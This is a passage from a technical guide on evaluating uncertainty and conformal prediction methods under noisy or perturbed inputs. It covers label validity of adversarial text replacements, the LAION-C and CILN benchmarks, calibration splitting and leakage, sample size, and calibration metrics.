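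Hauser and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how many whole texts keep their meaning. If a share p of single replacements is acceptable and the replacements are independent, all i replacements in a text are acceptable with probability pⁱ. For p = 24%, that is 5.8% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each program replaced, they estimated that 96–99% of the successful texts did not preserve the meaning.

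Replacements in the same text are not really independent. Hauser and colleagues expect this to make their estimate too generous, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But their standard is also strict, since they reject a whole text for a single poor word. They criticise Morris and colleagues' thresholds for excluding some replacements that people accept.

A change in meaning doesn't always change the label. A football report with three wrong-sense synonyms is still about sport, so Chiang and Lee's results on news topics show damaged text rather than false labels. A change in meaning is more likely to make a film review's label wrong, because that label depends on what the review says about the film. Occasionally the label changes even though the meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues give the example of a task that separates modern from Early Modern English,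 where replacing "why" with "wherefore" makes the original label wrong.

### Would random replacement do better?

A search for changes that make the model err tends to select ones that alter the meaning. Suppose 10% of possible replacements make a text's label wrong, and the model changes its answer after 80% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 replacements, 80 that make the label wrong and 45 harmless ones would change the answer, so 64% of the texts selected by the search would have wrong labels. Choosing replacements at random would produce wrong labels in only 10% of texts.

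Replacing random words with synonyms can still make a model perform worse. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short answers to science questions before and after random changes. Synonym replacement harmed the grading more than any other change, including typos and simulated scanning errors, whereas paraphrasing made little difference. In two cases they examined, a synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, which they suggest as a possible cause of the harm.

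The result for paraphrases supports their explanation, because a paraphrase also changes the wording but is meant to keep the meaning. Changing a single word is especially likely to make a science answer wrong. For example, "melts" is a synonym of "evaporates" in the sense of fading away, but a student who wrote that a puddle melts in the sun would deserve a lower grade. If teachers regraded the altered answers, their grades would show how much of the drop was due to model errors.

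### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) address both whether altered images keep their labels and whether they are new to the model. They designed six distortions that should be rare even in LAION, a large collection of web images used for training. They applied each distortion at five severities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, producing 131,040 images. To allow a fair comparison with people, they grouped the photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and removed by hand any photograph that showed objects from two classes.

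The table gives the settings and the average accuracy over all five severities. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall accuracy of the models listed in the results.

| Distortion | From mildest to strongest | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace parts of the image | tile size 4 to 28 | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
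| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the image | 224 to 60 columns | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Glitched: regions and colours shift sideways | 4 to 20 regions | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares become lighter or darker | brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the image | 150 to 1,000 shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
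| Stickers: small patches of other photographs cover the image | 100 to 1,200 patches | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

Li and colleagues tuned the highest severity level until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than guessing, which is about 6% accuracy with 16 classes. They spaced the other levels so that accuracy declined gradually.

The human results come from 19 university students who classified 600 images each, or 11,400 in total. The students worked in a dark room, saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They might have done better with unlimited time. The best person's overall score is an average of the top human scores on each distortion, so it doesn't describe a single student.

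Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people. But EVA-G's lead comes entirely from three distortions (checkerboard, shapes and stickers), on which it averaged 77%, compared with 47% for the best people. On the other three, the best people led by 64% to 58%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 since replaced by newer ones, scored 54.1% and 50.2% overall.

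High model accuracy doesn't prove that the altered images kept their labels. The stickers covered 66% of the object on average at the mildest severity and 92% at the strongest, and the shapes covered 62% to 93%. Li and colleagues suspect that some models identified hidden objects from the visible background. A model might answer "boat" because the picture shows water, when a careful person would say they can't tell what is on the water.

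To show that the images still contain useful information, Li and colleagues trained a model on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. This shows that the distorted images contain information that predicts the label, but not that a person could label them correctly. If a distortion hides nearly all of a boat, high uncertainty is reasonable even when the model guesses correctly, so a test of label-preserving noise should include only severities at which people still label the images accurately.

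Another problem with mosaics and stickers is that the inserted pictures can show objects from the task's own classes. GPT-4o labelled one mosaic of a fruit "butterfly", and its explanation was that many of the small pictures showed butterflies. This is an error because the instruction was to name the main object, but the image isn't a clean example of a fruit either.

### What the evidence of novelty can't prove

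Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that ImageNet-C is no longer new to models trained on web images. First, they searched LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for terms related to ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Second, models trained on web images do well on ImageNet-C but much worse on LAION-C. Third, they measured how far each benchmark lies from LAION in a network's feature space.

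For the third comparison they used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the mean features of two image collections and Σ₁ and Σ₂ for their covariance matrices, the distance is

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40, and between LAION and LAION-C it was about 70.

This shows that LAION-C looks less like typical web images than ImageNet-C does, but not that the distortions are absent from LAION. If one in every thousand images in LAION-400M were glitch art, the model would have 400,000 examples to learn from. But they would move the mean features by only a thousandth of the distance between ordinary and glitched images, so the FID would hardly change.

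The figure of 40 is also hard to interpret without the distance between LAION and the clean ImageNet photographs. If that distance were 35, the corruptions would have added little, but if it were 10, they would account for most of the total.

A distortion's difficulty is even weaker evidence that it is new to the model, because familiar distortions can also be hard. A model will fail on a completely black image however many black images it was trained on. High accuracy is just as ambiguous, since, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model may do well on ImageNet-C because it generalises well or because it was trained on the same kinds of damage.

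The search is the most direct evidence of the three. A few clear matches are enough to show that a corruption is familiar, but finding none is weaker evidence that it is new, because the search might have used the wrong words. The search also requires access to the training data, which many developers don't release. LAION-C may become familiar too, since later models can train on its published images or on copies of its distortions. A tester who needs an unfamiliar perturbation can invent one and keep it private until the test is over.

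### Soft labels for ambiguous images

When people disagree about a noisy image, a soft label can record the disagreement by giving each class its share of the answers. If 20 people label a blurred photograph of an animal and 11 say cat, 8 say fox and 1 says dog, the soft label is 55% cat, 40% fox and 5% dog. The set {cat} then covers 55% of the answers and {cat, fox} covers 95%, whichever animal was in the original photograph.

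CILN, a benchmark by Islam and colleagues, takes its soft labels from classifiers instead of people. It has 90 combinations of dataset, corruption and severity: 45 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 30 for handwritten digits and 15 for tables of personal data. Four networks of different designs vote on each photograph.

Islam and colleagues compare these soft labels with human ones using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the classifiers gave the blurred animal 90% cat, 5% fox and 5% dog, the distance from the human label above would be (0.35 + 0.35 + 0)/2 = 0.35. The human labels come from CIFAR-10H, which records how many people chose each class for CIFAR-10 images.

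| Corruption and severity | Distance from human labels |
|---|---|
| Frost, 1 | 0.13 |
| Pixelation, 1 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 0.51 |
| Frosted-glass blur, 3 | 0.65 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that mild corruptions come closest to human uncertainty. But the human labels in CIFAR-10H are for the original images, which gives mild corruptions an obvious advantage. Islam and colleagues warn that CIFAR-10H doesn't show how people would label severely corrupted images. The comparison therefore can't validate the soft labels for those images, where they would be most useful.

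The severe settings also show why classifiers are poor substitutes for people. With Gaussian noise at severity 3, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. People who can't make out a grainy photograph would be more likely to spread their answers over several classes. If the classifiers' soft labels favoured "frog" for an image of a bird, an uncertainty method that correctly favoured "bird" would lose points. Islam and colleagues note that using different classifiers as voters might shift the errors to another class.

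Some of the disagreement existed before the images were corrupted. With light frost, the voters' answers differed from the original labels 10.1% of the time, but only 2.8% of the time after Islam and colleagues removed every photograph that any voter had misclassified in its clean form. With Gaussian noise at severity 3, the same step reduced the rate only from 49.2% to 44.7%. Human checks need a similar comparison, because people also disagree about some clean images.

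Classifiers are still useful for scanning thousands of images to find those that are likely to be ambiguous. People should then supply the soft labels used to score the methods.

### Does artificial noise predict results on natural changes?

Even if altered inputs keep their labels and are new to the model, testing on them may not predict how the model handles natural changes, such as when users take photographs in new places. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, both artificial and natural. They found that models robust to artificial changes were often little or no more robust to natural ones. Most methods brought little or no improvement on natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left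 a large gap in performance.

Models with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs tend to do better on new ones too, and the comparison accounts for this. Suppose models that score 75% on the original test set usually score 63% on a new set of photographs. If a model trained on added noise also scores 75% and 63%, then even if it handles noise well, the training has not made it more robust to the new photographs.

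In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed the general conclusion. They collected new test sets, including artworks and naturally blurry photographs, and found that gains on artificial benchmarks could carry over to real changes. But methods that helped with changes in texture and fine detail did not help with some other changes, such as where in the world a photograph was taken.

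These findings are compatible if the result depends on what causes the change. Artificial blur imitates real blur, so training on one can plausibly help with the other. But no simple change to the pixels turns a shopfront in one country into a shopfront in another. Even among artificial changes, a training method may help with only some. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions.

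Natural test sets can also be familiar to the model. Li and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that found overlap between LAION-400M and test sets based on image style. A model may do well on drawings only because its training data included drawings.

Most of this argument concerns accuracy, but an uncertainty score could rise appropriately with artificial grain and not with real grain, even if accuracy fell equally on both. Rankings can also change between two artificial benchmarks. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 40 models on ImageNet-C and LAION-C and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs came in the same order on both (ignoring ties).

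To check whether uncertainty methods rank the same on natural noise as on artificial noise, a tester can collect a few hundred naturally noisy inputs, have people label them, and compare the methods on them. If the rankings differ, the natural inputs are the better guide for a system that will receive similar ones. The artificial inputs can still help explain the difference, because the tester knows exactly what changed.

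### A checking procedure

1. **Draw the sample.** Take 200 random items from each combination of perturbation and severity, before running the model on them. This is enough to estimate a 10% share of invalid items to within about 4 percentage points. If none of the 200 are invalid, the true share is probably below 1.5%. Add 200 clean items to measure how often the raters disagree with the labels anyway.

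2. **Choose the raters.** Have three people who did not make the items rate each one independently. They should know the language or subject well enough to label clean examples reliably. No rater should see two versions of the same source, because someone who has seen the sharp photograph will recognise the blurred one.

3. **Ask for the label.** Show the altered item without its original label and ask "Which of these labels fits?" Include "more than one", "none" and "can't tell" among the answers.

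4. **For text, ask about meaning afterwards.** Show both versions with the changes highlighted and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether the texts are "similar", because people may say yes to any two texts that share most of their words. Hauser and colleagues add that raters won't look closely at long documents, so they need to see the changed passages.

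5. **Apply a rule written in advance.** The rule shouldn't depend on the output of the model or the uncertainty method. Discarding the items that a model gets wrong would raise its measured accuracy and coverage.

For single items, a simple rule is:

| Answers from the three raters | Action |
|---|---|
| At least two give the original label | Keep the item |
| At least two agree on a different label | Discard the item or use the new label |
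| At least two say "none" | Consider it as an outlier |
| Anything else | Move it to a separate ambiguous set and collect more answers for a soft label |

Most test sets are too large to check completely, so testers also need a rule for keeping or dropping whole settings, such as a level of grain. For example, a tester might drop any severity at which raters keep a share of items more than 5 percentage points below the share for clean photographs. Suppose the raters keep 98% of the clean photographs and 98, 97, 94, 86 and 69% at five increasing severities of grain. Severities 1 to 3 stay in the label-preserving test, and severities 4 and 5 can go into a test of ambiguity. With 200 clean items and 1,000 noisy ones, three raters give 3,600 answers, which takes about five hours of work at five seconds each.

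If the tester discards individual items from the test set and the calibration set also contains altered inputs, the tester needs to filter the calibration set by the same criteria. Otherwise the discarding removes difficult items from only one set, and the two are no longer exchangeable.

When the rest of a test set stays unchecked, testers can use the estimated share of invalid items to calculate limits for coverage on the valid ones. If that share is w and measured coverage is m, coverage on the valid items must lie between (m − w)/(1 − w) and m/(1 − w). The lower limit applies if every invalid item counted as covered, and the upper limit if none did. With the 83% coverage and 10% wrong labels from the start of this section, the limits are 81% and 92%, so the tester can't tell whether the method reaches 90% until someone relabels or removes the invalid items.

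## Splitting, tuning and sample size for a fair comparison

A method may reach 90% coverage on noisy photographs because it handles noise well, because the tester calibrated it on the same noise, or because the test sample happened to be easy. Whether the tester can distinguish these explanations depends on how they split the data and how much they have.

### Three ways to calibrate

A tester can set a conformal threshold on clean photographs, noisy ones or a mixture. The table gives invented results for one model that labels photographs as cat, dog or fox. The target is 90% coverage, and the noise is grain.

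| Calibration photographs | Threshold | Coverage, clean | Coverage, grainy | Average set size, grainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.62 | 90% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Half clean, half grainy | 0.80 | 96% | 84% | 1.7 |
| Grainy | 0.90 | 98% | 90% | 2.1 |

Calibrating on clean photographs shows how unplanned noise affects coverage. The coverage theorem doesn't apply to the grainy photographs, so the 72% coverage is an empirical result about the model and the noise. Mixed calibration gives 90% coverage on a test set with the same half-and-half mix, which is the average of 96% on clean photographs and 84% on grainy ones. If users send mostly grainy photographs, coverage falls towards 84%.

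In matched calibration, the tester alters the calibration and test photographs by the same random rule, which restores exchangeability. Each photograph Xᵢ has a label Yᵢ, and Uᵢ denotes the random choices behind its perturbation, such as the severity and the pattern of grain. The altered photograph is T(Xᵢ, Uᵢ), where T is the same function for every photograph. If the original pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) are exchangeable and the tester draws every Uᵢ independently from one distribution, the triples (Xᵢ, Yᵢ, Uᵢ) are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Applying the same function to each triple preserves exchangeability, so the altered pairs (T(Xᵢ, Uᵢ), Yᵢ) are exchangeable too and the guarantee applies.

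The rule can be as harsh as the tester likes. Even a search for damaging word replacements preserves the guarantee if the tester runs the same search, with the same settings, on the calibration texts. But the rule must not depend on only the calibration set or only the test set. If the replacement words come from the calibration reviews, only a calibration review can get some of its own words back. Taking the words from the training texts avoids this.

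Under matched calibration, even a model that guesses therefore reaches the target coverage on average. With 1,000 calibration inputs, coverage averaged over all possible random splits of a fixed pool is 90.01% for any model, if no scores are tied. A measured 90% confirms only that the code works. Methods differ in the size of their prediction sets and in how evenly they spread coverage over severities and classes.

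Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, report matched calibration as a reference for methods that adjust a threshold set on clean images. With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet-C, matched calibration gave average coverage of 89.8%, 89.9% and 89.7% at severities 1, 3 and 5, with average set sizes of 10.7, 80.1 and 338.6 out of 1,000 labels. At severity 5, the guarantee held but the sets were nearly useless, while clean calibration gave coverage of about 30%. They call the matched result "optimal" because the adjustments do not change the model's scores, so none of them can be expected to beat a threshold set on labelled images of the same kind.

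Under clean calibration, coverage and set size both vary, so a method can raise its coverage by producing larger sets. The model in the table covers 72%, 84% or 90% of grainy photographs depending only on its threshold. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) therefore compares the coverage of methods at equal average set size, adding one constant to all of a method's thresholds to reach that size. Choosing the constant on the calibration data instead of the test data would be cleaner and would not change the paper's main result.

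### Keeping versions of one source together

All versions of one source item, such as a photograph and its grainy, blurred and foggy copies, belong in the same split. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the clean ImageNet validation photographs, so a tester who calibrates on clean ImageNet and tests on ImageNet-C may be testing on copies of the calibration photographs. Correia and Louizos point out this problem and use different photographs for each step: 300 clean ones for calibration, 300 corrupted ones for fitting their method, and 30,000 corrupted ones for testing. They redraw these sets with ten random seeds.

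The tester should split the list of sources before making the altered versions. If each photograph has five versions and a random half of the files goes to calibration, about 94% of the photographs end up on both sides of the split. Frames from one video, or passages from one article, should also stay on the same side, because they share a source even when unaltered.

In an extreme case of this leak, the tester calibrates on 300 photographs and tests on versions of the same 300 that barely change the scores. The threshold is the 271st smallest score, so measured coverage is 271/300, or 90.3%, however unusual those photographs are. On new photographs, the same threshold might cover 87% or 93%, and the leak hides this error, which the test was supposed to reveal. The leak also favours methods that learn from the calibration data, because they are then tested on the same photographs.

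Repeated sources cause a smaller problem inside the calibration set. If the set contains five photographs, each in 75 nearly identical versions, the formula sets the threshold at the 339th lowest of the 375 scores, which belongs to the photograph with the highest scores. The threshold is therefore the largest of only five independent scores, and it covers a new photograph with probability 5/6, or 83%. With hundreds of photographs the discrepancy is slight, but drawing one random version per source removes it.

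### Models that have trained on similar noise

Many networks learn from augmented images, which a program has randomly shifted, recoloured or otherwise altered. Researchers usually exclude the test corruptions from these alterations, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough. They trained several networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each with one type of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained with geometric changes did much better than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes brought no gain. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each photograph, and overlaid copies of a shifted photograph look like blur.

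They then measured this resemblance. For any alteration t, let f(t) be the average change it causes in a network's features. The distance between a set of augmentations A and a corruption c is

d(A, c) = min over a in A of |f(a) − f̄(c)|,

where f̄(c) is the average of f over random draws of the corruption. The formula uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one, because a few similar examples are enough for a network to learn from. In one test, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

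Across 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, though brightness was an exception. This is good evidence that resemblance matters, but it comes from one network design and 32 × 32 images. It also concerns accuracy rather than uncertainty.

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar and a CIFAR-10 counterpart to check whether robustness gains carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. They generated many new corruptions and kept ones that were far from the original types in feature space. Robustness augmentations did significantly worse on the new types, although some still beat ordinary training.

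The simplest precaution is to run all the uncertainty methods on the same trained network. An ensemble needs its own training, so its members should get the same augmentations as the single network it is compared with. Otherwise, a gain from training on blurry images may look like a gain from using an ensemble.

### Methods that alter their inputs

Some uncertainty methods perturb each input and measure how the prediction changes. If their perturbations resemble the test noise, they have an advantage that may disappear on other noise. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) studies one such method, decision consistency. It applies six mild changes (rotation, brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression) and records how often the predicted label stays the same and how much the confidence changes. All except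 rotation have a counterpart among the 19 corruption types in the paper's test.

The comparison used AUROC, which measures how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. On clean data, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.057 lower than that of the largest softmax probability for the main group of networks, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. On the four noise types in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, it beat the logit margin, the gap between the network's two largest raw outputs, by 0.05 to 0.11, but on blur it lost by about 0.04. Over all 19 types, it came slightly behind the largest softmax probability, at 0.828 against 0.835, so testing only on noise would have made it look like the clear winner.

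The advantage on noise makes sense because blurring a grainy photograph removes some of the grain, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the grain. But a user doesn't know in advance that grain will be the problem. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine the consistency measures with ordinary confidence scores, and its gain on noise depended heavily on its training data.

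| Labelled images used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same corruption type | 0.13 |
| All other types, including other noise | 0.067 |
| All types except noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

The gain almost vanished without labelled examples of noise. The 0.13 applies only to users who have already collected and labelled such photographs, so reporting it alone would mislead everyone else.

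Test-time augmentation also alters the input, but it averages the resulting predictions instead of measuring their disagreement. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, learned a weight for each of 12 alterations and then applied conformal prediction to the weighted average. On clean ImageNet at a 5% error rate, this cut the average prediction set from 5.64 labels to 4.89. Sets were also smaller on four ImageNet-C corruptions, with no loss of coverage compared with the unaugmented method. The alterations included blur, but its learned weight was consistently zero, so the gain did not come from preparing the method for blurry test images.

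These methods also use labelled data and computing time that a simpler method could have used. Shanmugam and colleagues used 20% of their labelled images to learn the weights and the rest to set the threshold. In a fair comparison, the simpler method gets the same number of labelled images and can use all of them to set the threshold. It should also get similar computing time, perhaps by running as a small ensemble, or the report should state how much computing time each method uses.

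Like training data, the 20% has to stay separate from the calibration set. In a similar case, Octadion and colleagues used the same images to fit a class-by-class correction and to set the final threshold. This gave 89.94% coverage, compared with 90.12% for an uncorrected threshold on the same test data. The loss is small, but their correction had few parameters, and a more flexible one could lose more.

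### Choosing the settings

Outlier detectors often have settings, such as which layer of the network supplies the features. Suppose a tester tries 20 settings, all with a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measurements will be 0.84 on average. Testing every setting on the same outliers makes the errors correlated, which reduces this inflation, but the comparison still favors the tuned detector over one with no settings.

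A setting chosen on one kind of outlier may also fail on another. For example, a setting chosen on bridges may work because bridges have straight edges, which other outliers may lack. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore provides separate validation outliers for choosing settings and keeps the test outliers for the final measurement. A tester with a small task can do the same, for example by tuning on bridges and furniture and testing on wolves and rabbits.

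Among ImageNet-C's four development types, speckle noise resembles the three noise types in the test set and Gaussian blur resembles the blurs, but none looks much like fog. By Mintun and colleagues' reasoning, tuning on the development types could help more with noise and blur than with fog. Results for each test type would show whether it did.

Tuning on the test set doesn't always matter, and a study can check whether it does. Kalita and Singh fixed the range of their settings before they examined the test results, and made their choices on separate data. Choosing the best weighting of the two consistency measures on the test data would have raised AUROC by less than 0.001. Octadion and colleagues tried several values of one competing method's main setting and kept the best result. Bias in a rival's favour is less serious because it makes it harder for the new method to come out ahead.

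### How precise a coverage figure is

Coverage varies with the draw of the calibration set even if the tester does everything right. For a given threshold, true coverage is the share of all possible new inputs whose true-label score is at or below it. If we replace each of the n calibration scores by the share of new inputs that score no higher, we get n values spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. With the k-th smallest score as the threshold, true coverage is the k-th smallest of these values, which follows a Beta distribution:

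coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with variance k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

This assumes exchangeable data drawn independently, without ties. For a 90% target and 1,000 calibration inputs, k is 901 and the standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points. With 300 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is 1.7 points.

Measured coverage is the share of inputs covered in a finite test set, so it only estimates true coverage. At 90% coverage, testing on m independent inputs adds a variance of about 0.09/m. The next table gives the standard deviation of measured coverage in percentage points.

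| Calibration inputs | Unlimited test inputs | 10,000 test inputs | 1,000 test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 inputs in each set, about 95% of correctly run tests will measure between 87.4% and 92.6%, so a result of 88.5% is not a sign of failure. The table also shows that a large test set can't make up for a small calibration set. Correia and Louizos had 30,000 test images, but the spread they report for matched calibration was still 1.6 to 1.9 points, about what the formula gives for 300 calibration images. The remedy is to repeat the experiment with new calibration sets, as they did.

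Coverage can vary more when the calibration set is clean. In the invented example at the start of this section, raising the threshold from 0.62 to 0.80 adds 6 points of coverage on clean photographs and 12 on grainy ones. In this range, a threshold error that shifts coverage by 1 point on clean photographs shifts it by about 2 on grainy ones. With 1,000 clean calibration photographs, the standard deviation of coverage on grainy photographs is therefore about 1.9 points instead of 0.9, not counting error from the test set.

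### Why 75 versions are not 75 photographs

With ImageNet-C's 75 versions of each, 1,000 photographs yield 75,000 test images. These don't carry the information of 75,000 independent ones, because a cat that is hard to recognise in fog is often hard to recognise in snow. Let ρ be the correlation between coverage of two versions of the same photograph, counting 1 for a covered version and 0 for a missed one. With N sources and v versions of each, the effective sample size is

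N·v / (1 + (v − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 75,000 / (1 + 74 × 0.5), or about 1,970. At 90% coverage, a method that misses one version of a photograph then has a 55% chance of missing any other version of it, compared with 10% if the versions were independent. The standard error of coverage is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 0.11 if every file is treated as independent.

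Adding more versions of each photograph adds little after the first few. Five versions of 1,000 photographs have an effective size of 1,667, and no number of versions can raise it above N/ρ, which is 2,000. Using 2,000 photographs with one version each reaches that limit with only 2,000 files. The extra versions are useful for comparing corruption types, but they do little to make the estimate of the average more precise.

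The formula assumes that every pair of versions is equally correlated. In practice the correlations vary, since fog at severity 4 is much more similar to fog at severity 5 than to pixelation. The formula is good enough for planning a test, but resampling the sources gives a better standard error once the results are available.

### When classes have too few test examples

Some studies report coverage for the worst class, which an average would hide. With few test examples per class, this figure can be far too low by chance, because it comes from the class with the unluckiest sample. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and a method's true coverage is 90% for each. The lowest measured coverage will typically be about 87% with 1,000 test examples per class, 71% with 35, and 50% with 10.

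Octadion and colleagues ran into this problem when their method for raising worst-class coverage seemed to work on ImageNet but fail elsewhere. On ImageNet they had around 1,170 test examples per class, and worst-class coverage rose by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0). In two collections of plant and wildlife photographs, the median class had three test examples in one and two in the other. They then shrank the ImageNet test set, keeping everything else fixed, and concluded that with fewer than roughly 35 test examples per class, nobody can demonstrate an improvement in worst-class coverage, even with an ideal correction computed from the test labels.

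The boundary is not sharp. The interval for their method's gain began to include zero somewhere between 35 and 75 examples, but in one passage they write that the ideal correction's gain disappears completely at three examples per class. They measured the boundary on only one dataset, at one error rate. The warning is still convincing. When they restricted the plant data to classes with at least 75 test examples, a gain of 1.9 points appeared, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.8, though this left only 98 of 1,081 classes. The wildlife data showed no gain even after a similar restriction, which they attribute to the method itself.

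ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. If half go to calibration, the other 25 are too few for a worst-class comparison on any single corruption and severity. Pooling all 75 versions of each photograph gives 1,875 files per class, but if results for versions of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5, those files provide about as much information as 49 independent photographs. A tester could instead group the classes, for example into 16 broad ones as LAION-C does, or report the average over the lowest-scoring tenth of classes, which depends less on chance results in a single class.

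### Comparing two methods on the same sources

Two methods tested on the same photographs share much of their luck, and a paired comparison removes the shared part. Suppose method A covers 900 of 1,000 photographs and method B covers 880. Only A covers 30 of them, only B covers 10, and they agree on the other 960. If the tester treats the two results as independent, the difference of 2 points has a standard error of 1.4, and the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7. The paired calculation uses the disagreements:

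standard error = √((0.030 + 0.010 − 0.020²) / 1,000) = 0.63 points.

The interval is now 0.8 to 3.2, which excludes zero. Set sizes can be compared the same way, by subtracting B's from A's for each photograph and averaging the differences.

If each photograph has several versions, the tester can estimate the error by resampling whole sources:

1. Give every method the same calibration sources, test sources and altered versions.
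2. For each version of each test source, compute the difference between the two methods.
3. Draw as many test sources as there are in the test set, with replacement, and take all versions of each one drawn.
4. Average the differences over everything drawn.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

This interval treats the thresholds as fixed. To include variation from the choice of calibration sources, the tester also resamples those sources in each round and recomputes both thresholds. The tester needs to resample the calibration and test sets separately, because drawing from one pool and then splitting it would put copies of the same photograph in both sets, which is the leak described earlier.

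Repeated random splits are a common alternative, but they overlap. Shanmugam and colleagues compare methods with a paired t-test over ten splits into equal halves. Any two splits of the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs share about half of their test set, so the ten differences aren't independent and the t-test overstates the certainty. This probably doesn't matter for many of the reductions in set size, which are large, but it could change the conclusion when two methods are close. Shanmugam and colleagues also correct for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, testing two equally good methods on all 75 combinations in ImageNet-C at the 5% level would produce about four false differences on average.

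Resampling only the images is not enough to support a claim about models in general. Kalita and Singh resample combinations of network and dataset, then random seeds within each combination, then images within each run. For their main comparison, this gave a deficit of 0.057, with an interval from 0.043 to 0.073. The 16 combinations came from only four networks and four datasets, so they are not fully independent, and resampling whole networks or datasets would probably widen the interval.

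## Scoring confidence and uncertainty estimates on the test sets

Some uncertainty methods output a number instead of a set of labels. The number may be a confidence, which is meant to equal the chance that the answer is right, or an uncertainty score, which only has to rank inputs usefully. The same method can do well on one evaluation measure and badly on another, so the tester needs a measure that fits what the number is meant to do.

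| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Are the stated confidences right? | Expected calibration error, Brier score |
| Do wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones? | AUROC for errors |
| Do outliers get higher uncertainty than ordinary inputs? | AUROC for outliers, false alarms at a fixed detection rate |
| Does abstaining help? | Error rate plotted against answered share |

An example with ten photographs shows how much these measures can differ. The numbers below are the model's confidence in its answer, which is its largest softmax probability. The uncertainty score is one minus the confidence.

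| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98, right | 0.96, right | 0.94, wrong | 0.92, right | 0.90, right |
| Grainy | 0.70, right | 0.65, right | 0.60, wrong | 0.55, right | 0.50, right |

### Are the stated confidences right?

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With N predictions in total and |Bₛ| of them in bin s,

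ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ|/N) · |accuracy(Bₛ) − mean confidence(Bₛ)|.

On the clean photographs, the model's accuracy is 80% and its mean confidence is 94%, a gap of 14 points. On the grainy ones, its accuracy is also 80% but its mean confidence is 60%, a gap of 20 points. If the bins divide at 0.8, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is the average gap, 17 points. With a single bin it would be 3 points, because the model's overconfidence on clean photographs and underconfidence on grainy ones largely cancel. A tester should therefore state the bins and compute the ECE separately for each severity.

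The Brier score needs no bins. With cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and rᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − rᵢ)².

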